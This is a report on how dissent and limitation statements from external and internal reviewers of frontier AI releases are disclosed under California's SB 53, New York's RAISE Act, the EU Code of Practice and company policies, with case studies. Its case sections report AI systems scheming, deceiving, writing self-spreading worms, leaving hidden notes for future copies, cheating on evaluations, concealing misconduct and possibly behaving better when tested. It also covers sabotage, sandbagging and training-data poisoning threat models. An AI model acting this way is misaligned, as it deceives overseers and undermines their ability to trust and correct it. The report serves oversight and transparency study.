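# Publishing dissenting reviewer opinions on frontier AI deployment decisions

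## Who reviews frontier AI models, and what must be published

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Before releasing one, a developer usually asks people inside and outside the company to test it and to judge the company's own account of its dangers, such as that it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Some of these reviewers disagree with the decision to release the model. If the company goes ahead anyway, the reviewer or the company can publish all or part of the disagreement, pass it in confidence to a board or a regulator, or leave it in an internal file. Courts, drug regulators, central banks and scientific journals faced the same choice long before AI developers did and settled it in different ways.

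In this report, a reviewer is anyone a developer or public body asks to assess the developer's safety evidence or argument. An external evaluator is a reviewer from outside the company.

### How a company decides to release a model

The developer first gathers results of tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of the safeguards, and records of how the model behaves when the company's own staff use it. Some developers organise this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Most of what the public sees comes in a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A developer also periodically sets out its evidence and conclusions about the risks of its models in a risk report, which does not necessarily coincide with a release.

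Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its review process in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the risk report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company will "usually" ask trusted outsiders as well. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any deployment that depends on it goes ahead. Afterwards they share the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. But if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and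 the Trust must first explicitly approve the report.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, oversees the company's *Preparedness Framework* and recommends what safeguards a model needs. The group can recommend release, stronger protections or delay, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, as AI News reported when OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025.

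Reviewers at both companies therefore advise the executives who make the decision. A reviewer who is overruled has little formal power left, and the effect of the objection then depends largely on who else learns of it.

### The reviewers

Internal reviewers generally see the most information about a model, but they also depend most on the developer because it employs them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. A reorganisation can suddenly remove internal reviewers from the process. External evaluators don't face this risk, but a developer can decline to invite them back.

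The best-known external evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named both as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, along with Transluce and Goodfire, two organisations that study the inner workings and behaviour of models. The four are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

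Governments also have testers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the UK AI Security Institute as having had access to an early snapshot of a model before release. It also describes how outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that its staff could reproduce them and compare them with internal results. The UK institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. These bodies' access ranges from what an ordinary customer gets to versions of a model without its safeguards.

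### What counts as disagreement

Suppose a developer concludes that a new model is safe to release because it failed a test of laboratory troubleshooting and a filter blocks questions about pathogens. This case and its reviewers are invented.

A dissent is an unresolved objection to the conclusion or decision, written down with reasons. A reviewer might write, "We got past the filter in nine of sixty attempts, and the release should wait." A concurrence accepts the conclusion but not the reasons or evidence offered for it, as in "The release is safe enough, but only because of the filter. The laboratory test proves little, since nobody gave the model a search tool." In a limitation statement, the reviewer reports having had too little time, access or information to support a firm view, as in "We had four days and no version without the filter, so we cannot say either way."

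Of the three, the limitation statement is the easiest to misreport. A system card can accurately name an outside body among the testers, and many readers will still take this as approval. A single review can also contain all three, on different risks.

An objection is unresolved if it still stands when the developer or regulator decides. If the developer repairs the filter and the reviewer withdraws the complaint before then, the objection is resolved.

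### What a publisher can print or withhold

A publisher can separate a dissent into the verdict (release or wait), the reasons for it, the supporting evidence, and the reviewer's name. In the invented case, the company could report only that one of three reviewers objected. It could also print the reason but withhold the nine prompts that got past the filter, or print everything except the name. Removing specific material before publication is called redaction. A reviewer may respond with a redaction statement, a public note on whether anyone removed material and whether the conclusions depend on it. A publication veto is much stronger because it gives the developer a contractual right to block an entire review.

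Opponents of publication give three main reasons. Publishing a dissent can create an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information, because the best proof that a safeguard fails is often a method for defeating it. It can release market-sensitive information, meaning non-public information likely to move the price of a company's securities. It can also have a chilling effect, in which reviewers say less or soften what they say because they expect their words to be published.

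These objections seem to apply to different parts of a dissent. The risk of spreading harmful knowledge comes mostly from the evidence. The verdict alone may affect a company's share price, and a nervous reviewer may worry mainly about being named. So a good argument for withholding one part is not necessarily an argument for withholding the others.

### California: SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines the frontier developers the act covers as those that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The act places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

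A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report, which can be part of a system card, must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved." Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

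That last phrase concerns involvement, so a developer could apparently satisfy it by naming an outside group and saying that the group spent three weeks on the model, without reporting what the group concluded. A wider reading is possible, because a large developer must describe in its published safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If outside testing is part of the assessment, the evaluator's findings are arguably among the "results" that the developer must summarise. Even on this reading, the developer writes the summary, and "results" covers a finding, such as that the filter was bypassed in nine of sixty attempts, much more naturally than an opinion that the company should have waited.

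SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that said all its reviewers agreed, knowing that one had not, would risk violating this rule. The text does not settle whether saying nothing about the objection would also violate it.

The developer decides what to redact and does not need an official's approval first. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and explain the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

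These safeguards apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the disclosure section, and SB 53 does not require a developer to publish an evaluator's own report. The clause therefore doesn't require a developer to explain leaving a critical review out of its transparency report, although the developer would have to explain blacking out a single paragraph of a review it included.

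Some disagreement can reach California's government in confidence. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. SB 53 also provides for reports from certain employees, which the Attorney General or the Office may pass to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. The summaries and employee reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized, aggregated account of the employee reports each year, so the public may learn how many there were but not what any one reviewer thought.

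Amendments to SB 53 described by a California State Assembly committee in July 2025 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. The enacted disclosure duties include no such audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises this absence, arguing that without strong outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The criticism has force, but the audits would have given dissenting reviewers limited help. Auditors were to check whether a developer had followed its own safety protocols, so a reviewer who thought the company had followed every step and still misjudged the risk would have had little to add.

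### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026, signed an amendment that reshaped it, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 no developer has to file a report under it yet.

New York's RAISE Act requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Amendments brought the act closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and both laws use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. MultiState's *New York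 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version drops the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts but keeps a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

An unresolved objection will therefore probably be handled much as it is in California. The developer writes the public transparency report, and would initially decide how to describe a reviewer's role and what to leave out. Without audits, the Act does not guarantee an independent document to compare with the developer's account. Internal reviewers are somewhat worse off than in California, because the Act gives them no protected channel of its own.

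### The European Union: the Code of Practice

The European rules distinguish between what developers give the regulator and what they publish. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to the most capable models, which EU law describes as having systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they meet the underlying AI Act. The Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules on such models on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

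Signatories to the Code must have qualified external evaluators assess a model before release. Under the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they are exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must treat the lack of external evaluation as added uncertainty when they assess the risk.

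The developer then writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. Two of its required parts bear directly on dissent: an explanation of how the developer decided to proceed, including "whether and how" the external evaluators' input informed the decision, and any available reports from those evaluators. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them.

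If an external evaluator has put an objection in a written report, the regulator should normally see it in the evaluator's own words. But the duty to hand over evaluators' reports is subject to existing confidentiality obligations, so a restrictive contract signed at the start could keep a critical report out of the file. The AI Office may also let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. The interim version must contain the developer's justification for release but need not include the external reports, so the regulator could read that justification about three weeks before it sees any external objections.

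External evaluators have an unusually good way to report limits on their work to the AI Office. The Model Report must describe the access and resources they received, but the developer may instead arrange for them to give the AI Office this information directly. Evaluators who had four days and a restricted version of the model can then say so in their own words. The AI Office can compare the time they had with the Code's standard, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

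The public gets much less. A signatory must publish a summarised Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but the Code does not list evaluators' objections among the summary's contents. The developer removes material to avoid weakening its safety or security measures and to protect sensitive commercial information.

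Evaluators who study a model after release have firmer rights. The Code bars signatories from retaliating against them for publishing findings, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as following the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure cannot let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. The Code sets no matching limit for evaluators who test a model before release, when a dissent could still affect the deployment decision.

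The Model Report need not include an employee's objection. The developer must keep track of its key decisions on systemic risk and give that information to the AI Office on request. The Code's signs of a healthy risk culture include freedom to challenge decisions and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. These help a determined objector, but they do not require the company to record that anyone objected.

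### What the companies promise

Anthropic's policy expressly provides for publishing disagreement. When the company commissions a full external review of a risk report, the reviewer must say whether it disagrees with any key claim and, if so, why. The reviewer also assesses the redactions, including whether any are material to a disagreement. Anthropic commits to asking for a written, public report. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture or cost, but under the policy they may otherwise publish freely, including about Anthropic's own conduct. The company issued separate terms for evaluators in October 2026.

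External review is compulsory when the risk report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or the Trust decide whether the redactions go that far. In other cases, external review is only an aim unless the Trust requests it. The Trust gained the power to request a review, and a say over who the reviewers are, in version 3.2 of the policy in April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log (2026).

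A published dissent would usually come after the decision it disputes, which further weakens the promise. Executives ordinarily approve the report before the board and the Trust see it. The external reviewer receives it within a week of when they do, and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external review before the board and the Trust conduct theirs.

Anthropic's board and the Trust receive internal feedback, and at least 200 employees can read the unredacted report. Staff may report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. However, an employee who thinks that everyone followed the procedure but reached the wrong answer has no breach to report, and Anthropic does not promise to publish the internal feedback in which that view might appear.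 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the risk reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend delaying a model and the leadership could release it anyway. According to AI News, the company has committed to publish its preparedness findings for each major model. But a company could publish all its findings about a model's capabilities without disclosing that executives overruled their advisers.

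The framework is due to change. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the existing framework to place its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI has separate protocols for the outside assessors it announced in November, which cover how disputes are resolved and when the assessors may publish.

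## What outside evaluators disclosed at model releases

METR first tested frontier models in pilots on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and it dates those pilots to March 2023. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and had no "right or responsibility to disclose" its findings, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR called this work informal pilots or research collaborations and did not want it described as an audit.

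METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its evaluations and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. The other three, on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, had no company involvement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models.

Much of what METR and other evaluators have published at model releases is about what they could not establish. Published advice on whether to release a model, or how to judge it, is harder to find.

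### Model access, information and time

An evaluator who complains of limited access could mean too little access to the model itself, too little information about it, or too little time, a distinction Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

With black-box access, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, but cannot look inside it. This category also includes access to versions of the model without safety training or with the filters turned off, and to the model's raw chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings or the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to the model, including the internal signals it computes as it works.

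Information covers the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures. A developer can share a little or a lot about each. For example, it might say only whether its test results conflict with the evaluator's, or it might hand over full reports and transcripts.

Outside evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues found that developers often allow much less than 20 days. External evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run their existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or rerun those that failed for technical reasons. The likely error is a false negative, meaning that they miss a dangerous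 capability.

Longer access has drawbacks too. The developer's staff must support the evaluators, the release may slip, and the model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators test a different model from the one the public gets. Deeper access also makes leaks more damaging. Charnock and colleagues think developers can largely manage these problems with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and secure document rooms.

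They combine model access and information into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they consider suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, which they consider suitable for a significant jump in capability. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, which they reserve for cases such as a step change in capability or a deployment decision that depends on the evaluation's results. More of one kind of access does not necessarily make up for less of another. For example, some hidden flaws are very hard to find without access to the model's internals, even for an evaluator who has seen all the training data.

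### From o1-preview to o3

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. METR had about ten days to test how well it and a smaller version, o1-mini, carried out software and AI research tasks on their own. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities."

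Without an upper bound, a test score shows only the minimum a model can do. To let a model act on its own, evaluators build a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. METR found that a little work on the scaffold improved the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A model that fails because the scaffold garbles its commands might succeed once someone repairs the scaffold, and outside users would have much longer than ten days to repair it. METR therefore couldn't say how much better the models would perform with more effort.

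The governments' testers were even more careful about the full o1 model, released that December. The American and British institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, tested it before release during a "limited period of access." US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as indicating whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release." They called their findings preliminary and partial, and noted that judging the size of a risk takes much more than measuring capability.

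The evaluators also explained why their results might not match those of the released product. The version of o1 they tested lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned to add, and had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff first ran the tests on practice tasks, looked for faults, adjusted the prompts and the scaffold, and ran the full tests. They then made another round of repairs and ran everything again. Even so, they expected users to discover techniques that would improve the model's performance.

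Their cybersecurity results show why a verdict would have been difficult, because a reader could reasonably see an advance in the American institute's results for o1 and none in the British institute's. The American institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best older comparison model. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private. o1 solved 79% of those at the level of a technically skilled non-expert, and the best comparison model solved 90%. Both solved 46% at the next level up.

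The institutes shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the release and wrote the report themselves. Their disclaimer makes it harder for a developer to present government testing as government approval. It also meant the report could not contain a dissent, because the institutes had ruled out giving any opinion on the release.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. METR placed the model between GPT-4o and o1 in the length of task it could complete, but used a scaffold tuned for o1, which may have put GPT-4.5 at some disadvantage. METR considered its evaluations insufficient to rule out large risks. With OpenAI's help, it had also begun to check the developer's internal results instead of relying only on its own tests, a kind of oversight it called promising.

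The time evaluators get for testing became a public dispute in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a "relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, and that it expected higher scores with more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR also wrote that testing capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". This criticism applies to every developer and would hold even if METR had been given much more time.

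The *Financial Times* had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models for safety, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI denied compromising on safety and said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. This reply and METR's statement can both be accurate, because automation can speed up the tests a company already runs but helps much less when an outside group is looking for a better scaffold or an unfamiliar failure.

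### What a reader can infer from a limitation statement

None of these statements was a dissent. METR did not object to the release of o1-preview or o3, and the institutes expressly declined to give a view on o1. An evaluator who reports having had too little time may privately think the model is harmless or dangerous, or may have no opinion. A journalist who cites such a statement as evidence that METR "opposed" a release is therefore misreporting it, as is a company that counts METR among the release's supporters.

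A limitation statement still affects how much a clean result should reassure readers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability, and that the tests for it never raise a false alarm. If thorough tests would detect the capability 90% of the time and they find nothing, the reader's estimate should fall to about 1%. If the evaluators had only a week, and their tests would detect it 30% of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate only to about 7%.

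A week of testing can miss dangerous capabilities, but its shortness is no reason to doubt any that the evaluators do find. For example, o1 solved 18 hacking challenges for the American institute, and a longer test could only have added to that number.

How much the limit matters to the release also depends on the developer's argument. If the safety case rests on the claim that the model is incapable of serious harm, an evaluator's failure to find an upper bound directly weakens it. The limit matters much less if the developer assumes that the model is capable and relies on filters and monitoring. In that case, it is more important to know whether anyone outside the company tested the filters. Readers therefore need to compare the evaluator's statement with the developer's reasoning, which they can't do if the system card prints only one of them.

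### GPT-5 and OpenAI's right of approval

METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025, which roughly meets the Code's standard. METR could also read the model's reasoning in full and received background information from OpenAI. According to OpenAI, outside groups also assessed other risks, including deception, cyberattacks and help with laboratory work.

This better access came with tighter control over publication. METR did the work under a standard NDA, and because it had seen sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and added that no other report on its website had needed a company's approval.

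METR considered whether GPT-5 could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, survive and spread on its own while evading shutdown, or sabotage its developer's tests and research. Its main measurement was the 50% time horizon. To calculate this, METR gives a model many software tasks, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR did not assess the model's alignment or risks from misuse, including help with biological and chemical weapons.

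OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether anything in the model's training or the company's own results would make METR's findings misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating on the tests, but it helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

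Lucas Sato of METR later listed what had been removed from the report during OpenAI's review: further details and specific wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that the removals did not affect the report's conclusions or tone, and considered the review reasonable for a public post that was never meant as formal oversight.

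Sato's account serves as a redaction statement, and it comes from the evaluator, which would have had reason to complain if OpenAI had interfered with its findings. But one item on the list, the wording of the assurances, is awkward because METR's confidence rested partly on them. An assurance that a company knows of no evidence against the results, for example, is weaker than an assurance that it looked for such evidence and found none. Readers who cannot see the wording have to trust METR's judgement that it was good enough.

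OpenAI kept the same right of approval over METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November 2025. This time METR printed a summary of OpenAI's assurances, including that the company knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed they were true.

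Because the assurances are published, outsiders can at least see which premises to challenge. METR also published a forecast that others could check. Its worst-case projection was that OpenAI's models might reach a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, which was still below the level it thought necessary for the catastrophes it was considering. METR acknowledged that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could make the projection wrong.

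### Published advice: Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, contained something much closer to a dissent. Apollo Research had tested an early development version of the model for strategic deception, using scenarios in which the model could better pursue a goal by deceiving the people in charge of it. This version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying it, either publicly or within the company.

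Apollo saw the snapshot try to write self-spreading computer worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Many of the scenarios were extreme, and Apollo thought the attempts would probably have failed in practice. These qualifications appeared with the advice, so readers could see that Apollo objected to the model's tendencies and did not expect this snapshot to succeed at sabotage.

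Anthropic did not release that snapshot. It had noticed in its own tests that early versions were far too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a business or developer gives a model before a conversation begins. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent this. After training the model further, it concluded from its own tests that the final model's tendencies were roughly in line with those of other models already in use.

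Whether Apollo's objection was unresolved when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 therefore depends on which version is meant. Apollo objected to the snapshot, and Anthropic effectively followed its advice by releasing a later version. But Anthropic itself supplied the evidence that the later version had been fixed. Even a brief second test by Apollo would have shown whether Apollo agreed.

The case is useful evidence about the information hazard objection. Anthropic published the verdict, the main reasons and several examples of the behaviour without giving readers much help in misusing the model. Reading that the model tried to write a worm, for example, does not teach someone how to write one. Apollo still worked with Anthropic after giving its advice, testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. It had less than a week for that work, according to Charnock and colleagues. The newer model deceived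 much less often, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it could tell it was being tested.

The second case, which concerns advice about evidence, is OpenAI's August 2025 release of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone could download and modify. A developer cannot recall such a model or keep its filters switched on, so OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that a hostile user could do with it. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured the result.

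OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review this method. They read a draft of the research paper and some unpublished details, and could question the researchers, but OpenAI did not ask them to repeat the experiments. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, the review depended mainly on information. The reviewers did not have to spend time repairing a scaffold, as METR had with o1-preview.

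OpenAI reported in the model card that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on fixing faulty laboratory procedures and introduced a new test of that skill with questions the model could not have seen before. It declined to drop an older test of laboratory protocols, which a reviewer had criticised as possibly contaminated and a poor match for real laboratory work. OpenAI accepted that the test had weaknesses but thought removing it would leave a gap.

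These figures combine the three reviewers, so they do not show how OpenAI treated any one of them. METR published its own account of its recommendations, and of which ones OpenAI had followed, on October 23, 2025, more than two months after the models became public. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) links to that account alongside its evaluations of individual models. People could learn from the account how OpenAI had handled advice, but it came too late to affect the original release, and OpenAI could not withdraw the models because their weights were open.

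A recommendation that the developer declines is an unresolved objection to part of the evidence. It becomes a dissent only if the reviewer also thinks that the developer's conclusion is wrong or that the developer should not have released the model. A reviewer could have wanted the old laboratory test removed and still agreed that gpt-oss was safe enough, which would make the opinion a concurrence. A count of accepted and rejected recommendations does not distinguish dissents from concurrences, so readers would also need to know whether each reviewer accepted the conclusion after the developer responded.

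### Reviews in 2026

By 2026, METR had difficulty measuring the most capable models. In a June summary, METR (2026) reported testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find the bound. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, evaluations and information from Anthropic.

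The problem was partly different from the one in 2024, when more time with o1-preview would have let METR repair its scaffold. For Mythos 5, METR first needed harder tasks, which a developer can't supply simply by postponing a release.

METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reported later in June, failed for a different reason. Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and updated answers to METR's questions about risk. This was generous compared with earlier releases, though Charnock and colleagues would still classify the model access as black-box.

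The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The standard method gave a figure slightly below the worst case METR had projected for April, but the upper end of its range was about three times as high. METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

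METR also found Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. The model had cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents that the company then reported to METR. This suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. A future model that misbehaved much less might worry METR more, because it could have learned to avoid detection. METR thought traditional pre-release testing could not establish whether a model had learned this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

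OpenAI again had to approve the post. METR's informal understanding was that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave conclusions about risk alone. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions, takeaways or tone, and METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information now public. But OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

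OpenAI's right is narrower than a publication veto, because METR could have published its own test results on a released model without OpenAI's approval. But in practice the right covers much of the important evidence, because METR's own measurement of Sol had failed and its conclusion relied partly on scores and incident reports from OpenAI. If that material had pointed to danger, METR would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish a dissent based on it. There is no evidence that OpenAI has ever blocked a dissent this way. Still, readers can infer less from the absence of dissent in an approved post than they could if METR had been free to publish one.

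This problem grows as evaluators rely more on information from developers. In September 2026, METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on evidence supplied by Anthropic (the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee) and on background from METR's earlier work. METR's own tests, run over 10 business days, only supplemented this evidence, whereas in 2024 its tests had been the main evidence. The newer approach probably gives a better picture of the model, but it also puts more of the evaluator's reasoning under the developer's confidentiality rules.

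Anthropic's terms for these summaries differ from OpenAI's. For Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft. Anthropic could then review and edit the draft, and METR signed off on the final text, which Anthropic printed in the system card. METR could refuse to put its name to an edit, but readers see only the agreed version and cannot tell how much Anthropic changed. These terms give the evaluator less freedom to publish than Anthropic promises in its policy to reviewers of its risk reports.

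METR (2026) had 10 business days to evaluate Opus 5.5, half the Code's standard, and used five tasks. It examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR stated that it did not verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and that its summary did not assess the model's alignment.

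The summary at the front of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a different impression. Anthropic reports there that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its research staff and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination." This may well be accurate, since a result can be consistent with a conclusion the evaluator didn't set out to verify. But the summary leaves out METR's caveat, which would have taken one more sentence, so someone who reads only the opening pages will probably take the statement as outside confirmation.

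The summaries can also be out of date when they appear. METR's statement on Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026, but gave its observations as of September 23, based on an early snapshot. METR (2026) considered the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers and, with some uncertainty, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. For its broader view, METR referred readers to a longer assessment of Anthropic that it had finished in the meantime, using much more internal information.

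## Published reviews of developers' risk reports

METR's statements at model releases are mostly about what its own tests could establish. When it reviews a risk report, it starts from the developer's argument and has to say which parts it accepts. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

In the first three reviews, METR stated whether it agreed with each major claim and rated both the reasoning behind it and the information Anthropic had given. METR also graded each objection by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty to a claim but does not change the conclusion. A critical issue makes METR significantly disagree with the conclusion, so it amounts to a dissent. METR found no critical issues in any of the three.

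### The pilot: agreement

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and similar models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It called this risk very low but not fully negligible. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. The report based its conclusion on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to hold dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

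In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted the conclusion and thought Anthropic's own evidence was good enough to support it. Its main objection was to the second claim. Opus 4 might have learned to pursue a bad goal "instinctively", without ever writing the goal down in its chain of thought, and Anthropic's tests would then have shown little sign of it. METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model, and its confidence in the conclusion fell only slightly.

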